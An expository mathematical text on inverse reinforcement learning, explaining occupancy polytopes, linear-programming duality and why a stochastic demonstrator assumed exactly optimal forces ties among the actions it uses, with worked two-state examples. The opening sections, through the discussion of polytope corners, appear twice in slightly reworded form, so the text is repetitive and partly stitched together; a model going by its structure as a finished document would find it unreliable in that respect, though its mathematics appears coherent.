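# Stochastic demonstrators and forced ties in inverse reinforcement learning

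## Rewards, policies and occupancy measures

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent, the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"), and looks for reward functions that would explain its behaviour. One practical reason to do this, as Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, is that a reward function can carry over to a new environment, while a copied policy is tied to the environment it came from.

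Suppose a traveller comes to the same fork repeatedly, taking the left road three times in four and the right road otherwise. An observer who assumes exact optimality, meaning that she collects the largest return possible under her own reward function, must conclude that the two roads are worth exactly the same to her. If either road were worth even slightly less, she would do better by always taking the other. The observer therefore has to reject what most people would guess, that she likes the left road somewhat better. The conclusion would be the same if the split were ninety-nine to one.

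An equality like this, which holds under every reward function consistent with the behaviour, is a forced tie. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the fact that someone sometimes turns right. Judging it requires a precise definition of "worth" and some idea of what behaviour can reveal about a reward function.

### The decision process

The standard setting is a finite discounted Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions. Taking action a in state s yields the reward r(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ₀, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

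A policy π gives each action a probability π(a|s) in each state. A deterministic policy picks one action per state. A stochastic policy gives positive probability to more than one action in at least one state. A policy's support in a state is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability there.

With a little more detail, the fork becomes such a process. The left road loops back and returns the traveller to the fork by the next morning. The right road ends at an inn, and from there she either walks or rides, reaching the fork the morning after. The process has two states, the fork and the inn, with two actions each. She starts at the fork, and γ is 0.9.

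The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, multiplied by 1−γ so that it is on the same scale as a single day's reward. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected discounted sum (without that multiplier) that the best policy collects from s onwards. The action value is what an action is worth if the agent acts optimally afterwards:

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over next states s′.

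The value of a state is the largest action value in it, v(s) = maxₐ q(s,a), which is the Bellman equation. An action's gap is the amount by which its value falls short of the state's value, v(s) − q(s,a). In the puzzle, "worth the same" means equal q. The roads can tie even if their immediate rewards differ, because the right road's q includes what happens at the inn.

### Counting visits

Policies are awkward to work with directly because return is not linear in the policy. Suppose each visit to the inn gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward, and let p be the probability of turning right. The return is then 0.9p/(1 + 0.9p). Doubling p from a quarter to a half raises the return only from about 0.18 to about 0.31, because a traveller who spends more nights at the inn stands at the fork less often.

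The usual remedy is to describe behaviour by how often each state-action pair occurs. The occupancy measure of a policy is

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1−γ makes the entries of d add up to 1. If the process stopped with probability 1−γ after every step, d(s,a) would be the probability that (s,a) is the last state-action pair.

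Return is linear in d almost by definition. Take the expected reward at each time, write it as a sum over state-action pairs of probability times reward, and swap the order of the two sums. The discounted probabilities of each pair collect into d(s,a), and the return is

r·d = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), summed over all pairs.

In any state the agent visits, dividing the occupancy measure d(s,a) by its sum over the actions in that state recovers the policy π(a|s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the policy is arbitrary in states the agent never visits, because no choice there affects d.

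For the traveller who goes left three times in four and always walks back from the inn, the pair (fork, left) has 30/49 of the occupancy, (fork, right) has 10/49, (inn, walk) has 9/49 and (inn, ride) has zero. The fork's total is 40/49, and dividing the 10/49 for (fork, right) by that total gives the one-in-four chance of turning right.

### The linear program and its dual

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The traveller can't be at the inn often without often taking the right road. The flow constraints express this, with one equation for each state s:

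Σₐ d(s,a) = (1−γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′), the last sum running over all pairs (s′,a′).

The left side is the total occupancy of s. The right side adds the contribution from starting in s to the contribution from arriving there, discounted by one step. At the inn, the equation is 9/49 = 0.9 × 10/49. At the fork, it is 40/49 = 0.1 + 0.9 × (30/49 + 9/49), where 0.1 comes from starting there and the rest comes from the left road and the inn. The occupancy measures that policies can produce are exactly the solutions of these equations with d ≥ 0.

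Finding an optimal policy is therefore a linear program: maximise r·d subject to the flow constraints and d ≥ 0. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the first. The flow constraints come one per state, so the unknowns here are numbers v(s):

minimise (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

It helps to read v(s) as a price for being in state s. Each constraint requires the price to cover what one action earns now plus the discounted price of wherever it leads. Prices that satisfy all of them are at least as high as the true values, and the minimisation pushes them down. Any such prices also bound the return of every policy. Multiply each inequality by d(s,a), add them all up, and the flow constraints collapse the result to r·d ≤ (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s). At the optimum the two sides meet, and the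 optimal values solve the dual. (Papers disagree about which program is the "primal". Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give that name to the one in v.)

### Corners, edges and faces

A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a line segment, a triangle or a cube. Müller and Montúfar (2022) recall in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* that the occupancy measures of an environment form a polytope, called the occupancy polytope, because the set is defined entirely by linear equations and the inequalities d ≥ 0.

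The polytope's faces are easiest to picture on a cube. A flat board pressed against the cube from outside touches it at one corner, along one edge or over a whole side, depending on the board's tilt. Each of these is a face. A corner is also called a vertex, and the whole cube counts as a face too. The board's tilt corresponds to the reward. A linear function like r·d increases in one direction, and it reaches its maximum over the polytope where a board at right angles to that direction touches.

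The traveller's polytope is a triangle. There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because someone who always goes left never reaches the inn, so the choice between walking and riding from there doesn't affect d. The other two corners are "always right, then walk" and "always right, then ride". The example traveller's occupancy measure lies on the edge between "always left" and "always right, then walk", with weight 30/49 on the first corner and 19/49 on the second.

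She now gets a reward of 1 for taking the left road, x for walking back from the inn, and nothing for the other two actions. The return is 1 at the "always left" corner and 9x/19 at the "always right, then walk" corner, so the first is optimal when x is 2 and the second when x is 3. All points on the edge between them have the same return only when x = 19/9, about 2.11, and then any mixture of left and right is optimal as long as she walks. At this x, both roads have an action value of 10, even though the left road gives an immediate reward of 1 and the right road gives none.

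Some deterministic policy is always optimal. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so its return is the same weighted average of the corners' returns and can't exceed the best of them. The corners belong to deterministic policies, because if a policy mixes two actions in a state it visits, shifting a little probability towards one action or the other moves d in opposite directions along a straight line inside the polytope, which is impossible at a corner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude that an optimal agent will typically use a single action in each state. Exact optimality therefore never gives a demonstrator a reason to vary its actions, and it permits variation only when the reward gives every point on an edge or side of the polytope the same, highest return.

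### The inverse problem

Forward planning starts with a reward r and finds an occupancy measure d in the polytope that maximizes r·d. The inverse problem is to find the rewards that could explain the demonstrator's occupancy measure. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, these are all the rewards r for which its occupancy measure attains the maximum of r·d, and they form the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility*, a 2025 paper on the limits of this approach, describes the set as "the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing".

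## Rewards, policies and occupancy measures

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent, called the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"), and looks for reward functions that would account for its behaviour. One practical appeal, as Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, is that a reward function can carry over to a new environment, while a copied policy is specific to the environment it came from.

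Suppose a traveller who repeatedly comes to the same fork takes the left road three times in four and the right road otherwise. An observer who assumes exact optimality, meaning that she collects the largest return possible under her own reward function, must conclude that the two roads are worth exactly the same to her. If either road were worth even slightly more, she would do better by always taking it. The same conclusion would follow if she went left ninety-nine times in a hundred, although most people would guess from either split that she likes the left road somewhat better.

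An equality like this, which holds under every reward function consistent with the behaviour, is a forced tie. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the fact that someone sometimes turns right. Judging it requires a precise definition of "worth" and some idea of what behaviour can reveal about a reward function.

### The decision process

The standard setting is a finite discounted Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Taking action a in state s earns the reward r(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ₀. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

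A policy π gives each action a probability π(a|s) in each state. It is deterministic if it picks one action in every state, and stochastic if it gives positive probability to more than one action in at least one state. The policy's support in a state is the set of actions that have positive probability there.

Adding a little detail turns the fork into such a process. The left road loops back to the fork, and the traveller returns by the next morning. The right road ends at an inn. From there she either walks or rides back to the fork, arriving the morning after. The process has two states, the fork and the inn, with two actions each. She starts at the fork, and γ is 0.9.

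The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, multiplied by 1−γ so that it is on the same scale as a single day's reward. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected discounted sum (without that multiplier) that the best policy collects from s onwards. The action value is what an action is worth if the agent acts optimally afterwards:

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over next states s′.

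The value of a state is the largest action value in it, v(s) = maxₐ q(s,a), which is the Bellman equation. An action's gap is the amount by which it falls short of this value, v(s) − q(s,a). In the puzzle, "worth the same" means equal q. The roads can have different immediate rewards and still tie, because the right road's q includes what happens at the inn.

### Counting visits

Working with policies directly is awkward because return is not a linear function of the policy. Suppose each visit to the inn gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, and let p be the probability of turning right. The return is then 0.9p/(1 + 0.9p). Doubling p from a quarter to a half raises the return only from about 0.18 to about 0.31, because a traveller who spends more nights at the inn is at the fork less often.

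The usual remedy is to describe behaviour by how often each state-action pair occurs. The occupancy measure of a policy is

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1−γ makes the entries of d add up to 1. If the process stopped with probability 1−γ after every step, d(s,a) would be the probability that (s,a) was the last state-action pair.

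Return is linear in d almost by definition. Take the expected reward at each time, write it as a sum over state-action pairs of probability times reward, and swap the order of the two sums. The discounted probabilities of each pair collect into d(s,a), and the return is

r·d = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), summed over all pairs.

Replacing a policy with its occupancy measure loses very little information. In any state the agent visits, dividing d(s,a) by the sum of d over all actions in that state gives π(a|s). In states it never visits, the policy is arbitrary, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because no choice there affects d.

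If the traveller goes left at the fork three times in four and always walks back from the inn, the occupancy measure is 30/49 for (fork, left), 10/49 for (fork, right), 9/49 for (inn, walk) and 0 for (inn, ride). The fork's total occupancy is 40/49, and dividing 10/49 by 40/49 recovers the policy's 1/4 probability of turning right.

### The linear program and its dual

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The traveller can't be at the inn often without often taking the right road. The flow constraints express this, with one equation for each state s:

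Σₐ d(s,a) = (1−γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′), the last sum running over all pairs (s′,a′).

The left side is the total occupancy of s. The right side adds the contribution from starting in s to the contribution from arriving there from the previous step, discounted once. At the inn, the equation is 9/49 = 0.9 × 10/49. At the fork, it is 40/49 = 0.1 + 0.9 × (30/49 + 9/49), where the 0.1 comes from starting there and the rest comes from the left road and the inn. The occupancy measures that policies can produce are exactly the solutions of these equations with d ≥ 0.

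Finding an optimal policy is therefore a linear program: maximise r·d subject to the flow constraints and d ≥ 0. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the first. The flow constraints come one per state, so the unknowns here are numbers v(s):

minimise (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

It helps to read v(s) as a price for being in state s. Each constraint requires the price to cover what one action earns now plus the discounted price of wherever it leads. Prices that satisfy all of them are at least as high as the true values, and the minimisation pushes them down. Any such prices also bound the return of every policy. Multiply each inequality by d(s,a), add them all up, and the flow constraints collapse the result to r·d ≤ (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s). At the optimum the two sides meet, and the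 optimal values solve the dual. (Papers disagree about which program is the "primal". Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give that name to the one in v.)

### Corners, edges and faces

A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a line segment, a triangle or a cube. The occupancy measures of an environment form a polytope, called the occupancy polytope, because only linear equations and the inequalities d ≥ 0 define the set, as Müller and Montúfar (2022) recall in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*.

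A cube illustrates the polytope's faces. A flat board pressed against the cube from outside touches it at one corner (a vertex), along one edge, or over a whole side, depending on the board's tilt. Each of these contact sets is a face, and by convention the whole cube is a face too. The board's tilt corresponds to the reward r. The linear function r·d increases in the direction of r, and its maximum over the polytope is where a board perpendicular to that direction touches the polytope.

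The traveller's polytope is a triangle. The four deterministic policies give only three corners, because someone who always goes left never reaches the inn, so the choice between walking and riding from there doesn't affect d. The corners are "always left", "always right, then walk" and "always right, then ride". The occupancy measure of the traveller in the example lies on the edge between the first two, with weights 30/49 and 19/49 respectively.

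Suppose she gets a reward of 1 for taking the left road, x for walking back from the inn, and 0 for the other two actions. The return is 1 at the "always left" corner and 9x/19 at the "always right, then walk" corner, so the first is better when x is 2 and the second when x is 3. The two corners tie only at x = 19/9, about 2.11. The whole edge between them is then optimal, so she can mix left and right in any proportion as long as she walks. At that value of x, both roads have an action value of 10, even though the left road gives an immediate reward of 1 and the right road gives none.

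Some deterministic policy is always optimal. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so its return is the same weighted average of the corners' returns and can't exceed the best of them. The corners belong to deterministic policies, because if a policy mixes two actions in a state it visits, shifting a little probability towards one action or the other moves d in opposite directions along a straight line inside the polytope, which is impossible at a corner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) conclude in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an optimal agent will typically use a single action in each state. Exact optimality therefore never gives a demonstrator a reason to vary its actions, and a demonstrator can vary them and remain optimal only when a whole edge or side of the polytope shares the maximum return.

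### The inverse problem

Forward planning takes a reward r and finds the occupancy measures d that maximize r·d over the polytope. The inverse problem is to find the rewards that the demonstrator's occupancy measure maximizes. Under exact optimality, the answer is the feasible reward set: all rewards r for which the demonstrator's occupancy measure attains the maximum of r·d. This set contains every reward the demonstrator may be pursuing, including the true one.

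Rearranging the definition of the action value shows what these rewards look like. Any reward at all satisfies

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − (the action gap of a in s).

Metelli and colleagues turned this into a full description of the feasible set. The feasible rewards are exactly those that can be built from any function v of the state and a penalty for each action in each state, where the penalty is zero for actions the demonstrator takes there and zero or more for actions it never takes. The zero penalties produce the forced ties. This description assumes that the policy is optimal in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work from the occupancy measure instead, which leaves the penalties free in states the demonstrator never reaches. For example, observing a traveller who always goes left gives no information about the rewards for walking and riding.

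This description depends on the probabilities π(a|s) only through whether each is zero. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) makes the same observation for problems with a fixed number of steps: it matters whether the demonstrator plays an action, but not how often. Treating the three-to-one split as evidence requires a different model of behaviour, such as one in which better actions are merely more probable.

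A constant reward is always feasible. The entries of d add up to 1, so a reward of c everywhere gives every policy a return of c, and every policy is optimal. An algorithm that searches only for some feasible reward may therefore return a constant one. Because a constant reward fits any behaviour, an observer can never learn from exactly optimal behaviour that one action is strictly better than another. The observer can learn only that the actions taken are at least as good as the rest, and sometimes that several of them are equal.

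The other change to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal is potential shaping, which adds φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) φ(s′) for any function φ of the state. Multiplying each flow constraint by φ(s) and summing shows that the extra return is (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) φ(s), which depends on the starting distribution and not on the policy. Differences in return between policies therefore stay the same, so the change never shows in behaviour. If φ is 10 at the inn and 0 at the fork, the traveller's reward for taking the right road falls by 9, and her reward for leaving the inn by either route rises by 10, which is worth 9 a day earlier. She will travel the same way whether she dislikes the right road and likes the inn or cares about neither. Shaping also preserves ties, because it adds φ(s) to the value of every action in state s and so leaves the differences between those actions unchanged.

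Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced potential shaping as a way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy. They also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further knowledge of the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this geometrically. Projecting a reward onto the directions in which the occupancy polytope extends removes potential shaping and, for rewards that depend on the next state, any redistribution of reward among next states that keeps the expected reward the same.

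The modern study of feasible rewards starts with Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, found that the set was too large to be useful, and proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell assumed a deterministic demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state. The first assumption has lasted, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, still formulate the exactly optimal case for a deterministic policy and reserve stochastic policies for their noisy models. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so its optimality doesn't force any actions to tie, and the traveller's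 problem arises only when the same definition is applied to a stochastic policy.

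## Finding the demonstrator's face and the ties it forces

If an exactly optimal demonstrator varies its actions, its occupancy measure lies inside an edge, a side or the whole polytope, and every point of that face must earn the same return. An observer who knows the face can therefore work out the ties. To show how to find the face, an example in which every policy visits every state is simpler than the traveller's triangle, where some policies never reach the inn.

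The process has two states, X and Y, and is equally likely to start in either. In each state, the demonstrator can stay or go to the other state. The discount factor γ is 1/2. At X, the demonstrator stays with probability 3/4 and goes to Y with probability 1/4. At Y, it always stays.

The total occupancy of X, d(X), satisfies the flow constraint d(X) = 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 × d(X). The 1/4 comes from starting at X, and the second term comes from staying there. Y adds no term because the demonstrator never goes back from Y to X. The solution is d(X) = 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for Y. The first row of the table splits these totals by action, and the other rows give the occupancies of the four deterministic policies.

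| Policy | (X, stay) | (X, go) | (Y, stay) | (Y, back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stay at X, stay at Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go from X, stay at Y | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Stay at X, go back from Y | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Go from X, go back from Y | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The demonstrator's row is 0.6 times the second row plus 0.4 times the third, so it lies on the edge between "always stay" and "go from X, stay at Y". The weight on "always stay" is 0.6, even though the demonstrator stays at X with probability 3/4, because an agent that always goes from X leaves at once and makes few choices there. It therefore takes a larger share of that agent's behaviour to produce a given number of departures.

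*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) gives the exact conversion from action probabilities to weights for two policies that differ in a single state. A policy's weight is the demonstrator's probability of taking that policy's action in the state, times the demonstrator's occupancy of the state, divided by the policy's own occupancy of it. The weight is 3/4 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.6 for staying and 1/4 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.4 for going. The same formula gives the traveller's weights of 30/49 and 19/49.

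Suppose an agent used the weights 0.6 and 0.4 as probabilities to pick one of the two deterministic policies at the start of each run, then followed that policy throughout. It would have the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator, and therefore the same return under every reward.

### Finding the minimal face

The minimal face of a point is the smallest face of the polytope that contains the point. *The intrinsic core and minimal faces of convex sets* (2021) explains that each point has exactly one minimal face, and describes this face by the directions in which one can move both forwards and backwards from the point without leaving the set. From the demonstrator's point, one can move towards either more staying at X or more going. The occupancy of (Y, back) can only increase, because it is zero.

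The minimal face F is the set of occupancy measures d that satisfy the flow constraints, d ≥ 0, and d(s,a) = 0 for every state-action pair where the demonstrator's occupancy is zero. In the example, the only such pair is (Y,back), so F is the edge between the two corners whose policies never go back.

F is a face because it is exactly the set of optimal points when the reward is 0 for every pair the demonstrator uses and −1 for every other pair. No policy has a return above 0, and a policy's return is 0 only if it avoids all the penalised pairs. *Basic Polyhedral Theory* (2010) gives the general fact that the non-empty faces of a polytope are the sets of optimal solutions to linear programs over it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, use the same reward to point out that at least one reward always makes the observed behaviour optimal.

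No face smaller than F contains the demonstrator's occupancy measure e. Let d be any other point in F. The line from d through e continues to e + t(e − d), where t is small and positive. This point satisfies the flow constraints because d and e both do, and it is non-negative for small enough t because d is positive only where e is positive. So e lies strictly between d and another point of the polytope.

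Under any reward that makes e optimal, neither end of the line can have a higher return than e. Return changes linearly along the line, so both ends must have the same return as e. Every point of F is therefore optimal whenever the demonstrator is, and any face that contains e must contain all of F.

The dimension of F is the sum, over the states the demonstrator visits, of the number of actions it uses there minus one. Each state-action pair it uses adds one free variable, and the flow constraint at each visited state removes one. These constraints are independent because, when γ is less than 1, fixing one used action in each visited state gives a system with exactly one solution. In unvisited states, the constraint reduces to 0 = 0. In the example, the dimension is (2 − 1) + (1 − 1) = 1, so F is an edge. If a demonstrator used three actions in one state, two in another, and one in every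 other state it visited, its face would have dimension three.

### Faces as lists of permitted actions

In a single state, the possible action probabilities form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A policy consists of one point from each state's simplex, so the set of policies is a product of simplices. Müller and Montúfar prove that if every state has positive occupancy under every policy, the occupancy polytope has the same face structure as this product, with the same number of faces in each dimension and the same neighbours. This condition holds if the starting distribution covers all states and γ is below 1, or if a transition from any state-action pair can lead to any state and γ is above 0.

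Choosing a face is then the same as choosing a non-empty set of permitted actions in each state. With two actions there are three such sets per state, so the X and Y example has nine faces: four corners, four edges and the whole quadrilateral. The quadrilateral's corners and edges connect like those of a square, although no two of its sides are parallel. Three states with two actions each give a distorted cube, which *Algebraic optimization of sequential decision problems* (2022) illustrates.

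The traveller's process doesn't satisfy the condition. Its two states with two actions each would otherwise give a quadrilateral, but one edge shrinks to the "always left" corner. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, deal with the same problem in processes that last a fixed number of steps. They fix an arbitrary action in each state a policy can't reach, so that different policies with the same occupancies count as one. The recipe for the minimal face works with or without the condition, because it uses the demonstrator's occupancies and doesn't depend on which states other policies would visit.

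### From the face to the tie

The edge gives equal returns for two policies. A statement about two action values takes one more step, which goes through the dual program.

For a given reward r, let v be the optimal state values, and write g(s,a) = v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for the action gap. No gap is negative. Multiply each gap by the demonstrator's occupancy of that pair and add them up. The flow constraints simplify the sum to

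Σ d(s,a) g(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − r·d.

The right side is the best possible return minus the demonstrator's return, so it is zero if the demonstrator is exactly optimal. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only when every term is zero, so d(s,a) g(s,a) = 0 for every pair. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that the gap is zero wherever the occupancy is positive. Therefore, all the actions the demonstrator uses in a state s that it visits have value v(s), so they tie.

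In the example, staying at X forever gives v(X) = r(X,stay) + v(X)/2, so v(X) = 2r(X,stay). In the same way, v(Y) = 2r(Y,stay). The demonstrator also uses "go", which must have zero gap as well, so v(X) = r(X,go) + v(Y)/2. Substituting the two values gives the forced tie:

r(X,go) = 2r(X,stay) − r(Y,stay).

The demonstrator never goes back from Y, so the gap there only has to be non-negative:

r(Y,back) ≤ 2r(Y,stay) − r(X,stay).

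Suppose staying gives a reward of 1 at X and 2 at Y. Then "go" must give exactly 0. An agent at X that considered only immediate reward would prefer to stay, but the tie is in long-run value, as at the traveller's fork. Staying at X forever has value 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and going has value 0 plus half of Y's value of 4, which is also 2. The reward for going back can be anything up to 3.

The table confirms this. With these rewards, "stay at X, stay at Y" returns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and "go from X, stay at Y" returns 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If the reward for "go" were 0.01 instead of 0, the second policy would return 1.5025, and the demonstrator would make a mistake every time it stayed at X.

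*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) carries out the same derivation for continuous states and actions, with costs in place of rewards. The demonstrator's choices can depend on its whole history, because the argument uses only the occupancy measure. A demonstrator that left X on every fourth visit, rather than at random, would therefore force the same tie.

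An observer who pools data from different people can also create a tie that none of them would have forced separately. Kim and colleagues study several demonstrators who share a reward, and intersect their feasible sets. Suppose one demonstrator always stays at X, another always goes, both always stay at Y, and the observer treats both as exactly optimal. Each is deterministic and forces no tie alone. Together, they require both ends of the edge to be optimal, which leaves exactly the feasible set of the three-to-one demonstrator.

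### The explicit form

Complementary slackness also works in reverse, which proves the description of the feasible set in terms of state values and penalties. When the demonstrator visits every state, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − g(s,a),

where v is any function of the state, g(s,a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator uses, and g(s,a) is any non-negative number for the others. To check that such a reward works, note that v satisfies the dual constraints, so no policy can return more than (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s). The demonstrator reaches this bound, because it never takes an action with a positive gap.

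For the example, the form gives four rewards in terms of three free numbers v(X), v(Y) and g ≥ 0:

- r(X,stay) = v(X)/2
- r(X,go) = v(X) − v(Y)/2
- r(Y,stay) = v(Y)/2
- r(Y,back) = v(Y) − v(X)/2 − g

Setting v(X) = 2 and v(Y) = 4 gives the earlier rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and g is the amount by which r(Y,back) falls short of 3.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts the form to processes with a fixed number of steps and interprets the terms in v as reward shaping. They are exactly the potential shaping terms that can never be identified from behaviour. Apart from shaping, a feasible reward consists only of penalties on actions the demonstrator never takes.

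The probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 do not appear in this form, which agrees with the 2023 finding by Metelli and colleagues that only the support matters. A demonstrator that chose to stay at X 99 times in 100 would be about 98% of the way along the edge towards "always stay", and one that split its choices evenly would be a third of the way. Both points have the same minimal face, so they force the same tie.

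If the demonstrator always chooses "stay" in X, it is at a corner, the equality relaxes to r(X,go) ≤ 2r(X,stay) − r(Y,stay), and the reward for "go" can be arbitrarily low. The bound that Metelli and colleagues prove on how far the feasible set can move has the same jump. A small error in the transition probabilities adds little to the bound. A change in the policy adds nothing if the support stays the same, but it adds a fixed amount if it gives positive probability to an action that had none, whether that probability is a half or one in a million.

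### Forced ties and accidental ones

A feasible reward can create more ties than the demonstrator forces. In the example, if the reward for "back" is exactly 3, all four corners have a return of 1.5 and every policy is optimal. If it is less than 3, only the policies on the edge are optimal. The observer needs to know which ties are unavoidable and which come from an unlucky choice of reward.

The answer uses the fact that the feasible rewards for a fixed demonstrator form a convex cone, meaning that adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible reward. This cone is the normal cone of the polytope at e. Its relative interior consists of the rewards from which one can move a short way in any direction in the cone's linear span and stay in the cone. For example, a line segment drawn on a sheet of paper has no interior as part of the sheet, but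 its relative interior is the segment without its endpoints. In the explicit form, when the demonstrator visits every state, the relative interior consists of the rewards whose penalties on unused actions are all strictly positive.

Kim and colleagues prove that a reward in the relative interior of the set of feasible rewards makes exactly the minimal face F optimal. Every feasible reward makes all of F optimal, so they only need to show that nothing outside F is optimal, which they do by contradiction.

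Let r be in the relative interior, and suppose that some point y outside F is also optimal under r, so that r·y = r·e. Let b be the reward that pays 0 for the pairs the demonstrator uses and −1 for the rest. It is feasible, and b·y < b·e because y uses at least one penalised pair. Now take a short step from r directly away from b, to the reward r + ε(r − b) with ε small and positive. Because r is in the relative interior, this new reward is still feasible. But the return of y under it exceeds the return of e by

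(1 + ε)(r·y − r·e) − ε(b·y − b·e) = ε(b·e − b·y) > 0.

So e isn't optimal under the new reward, which contradicts its being feasible. No such y exists, and the optimal points are exactly F.

Kim and colleagues restrict rewards to non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which requires one extra step. They can always add a constant to make the entries positive and then rescale them, because adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal.

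The forced ties are therefore exactly those among actions the demonstrator uses in the same visited state. Some feasible reward makes every unused action in a visited state strictly worse than the used ones, so a tie with an unused action is never forced. The lemma also limits what a well-chosen reward can recover. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says, in describing the feasible set, that strict penalties on unused actions make the demonstrator's policy uniquely optimal. This holds for a deterministic demonstrator, but for the one in the example, every policy on the edge is optimal, including "always stay". When the demonstrator varies its actions in several states, the face also contains policies that combine those actions in ways the demonstrator may never have shown.

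### Counting what is left

Each independent tie removes one dimension from the feasible set. A process with |S| states and |A| actions in each has |S| × |A| rewards to determine. The dimension of the feasible set is |S| × |A| minus the dimension of the minimal face. The example has four rewards, and the possibilities are as follows.

| Demonstrator | Minimal face | Dimension of face | Dimension of feasible set |
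|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Corner | 0 | 4 |
| Varies at X only | Edge | 1 | 3 |
| Varies at X and Y | Whole quadrilateral | 2 | 2 |

The 3 in the middle row matches the three free numbers v(X), v(Y) and g in the explicit form. Kim and colleagues make their rewards add up to 1, so each count in the last column would be one lower in their paper.

The bottom row covers full support, where the demonstrator uses every action in every state. With no unused actions, every penalty g(s,a) is zero and the explicit form contains only the shaping terms. Every feasible reward is therefore equivalent to zero reward everywhere. Suppose the demonstrator in the example goes back from Y once in a thousand visits. If the rewards for the other pairs are 1, 0 and 2, the reward for "back" must now be exactly 3, and all policies return 1.5. An observer who assumes exact optimality must conclude from these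 rare trips that the demonstrator is indifferent between all actions in every state.

The same collapse occurs throughout inverse optimisation, which infers an objective from an observed decision. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2020) states the general rule that only the zero objective can explain a decision if the set of possible decisions has full dimension and the observed one is not on its boundary. If an objective increased in some direction, a step in that direction would improve on the observed decision, and such a step is always possible from an interior point.

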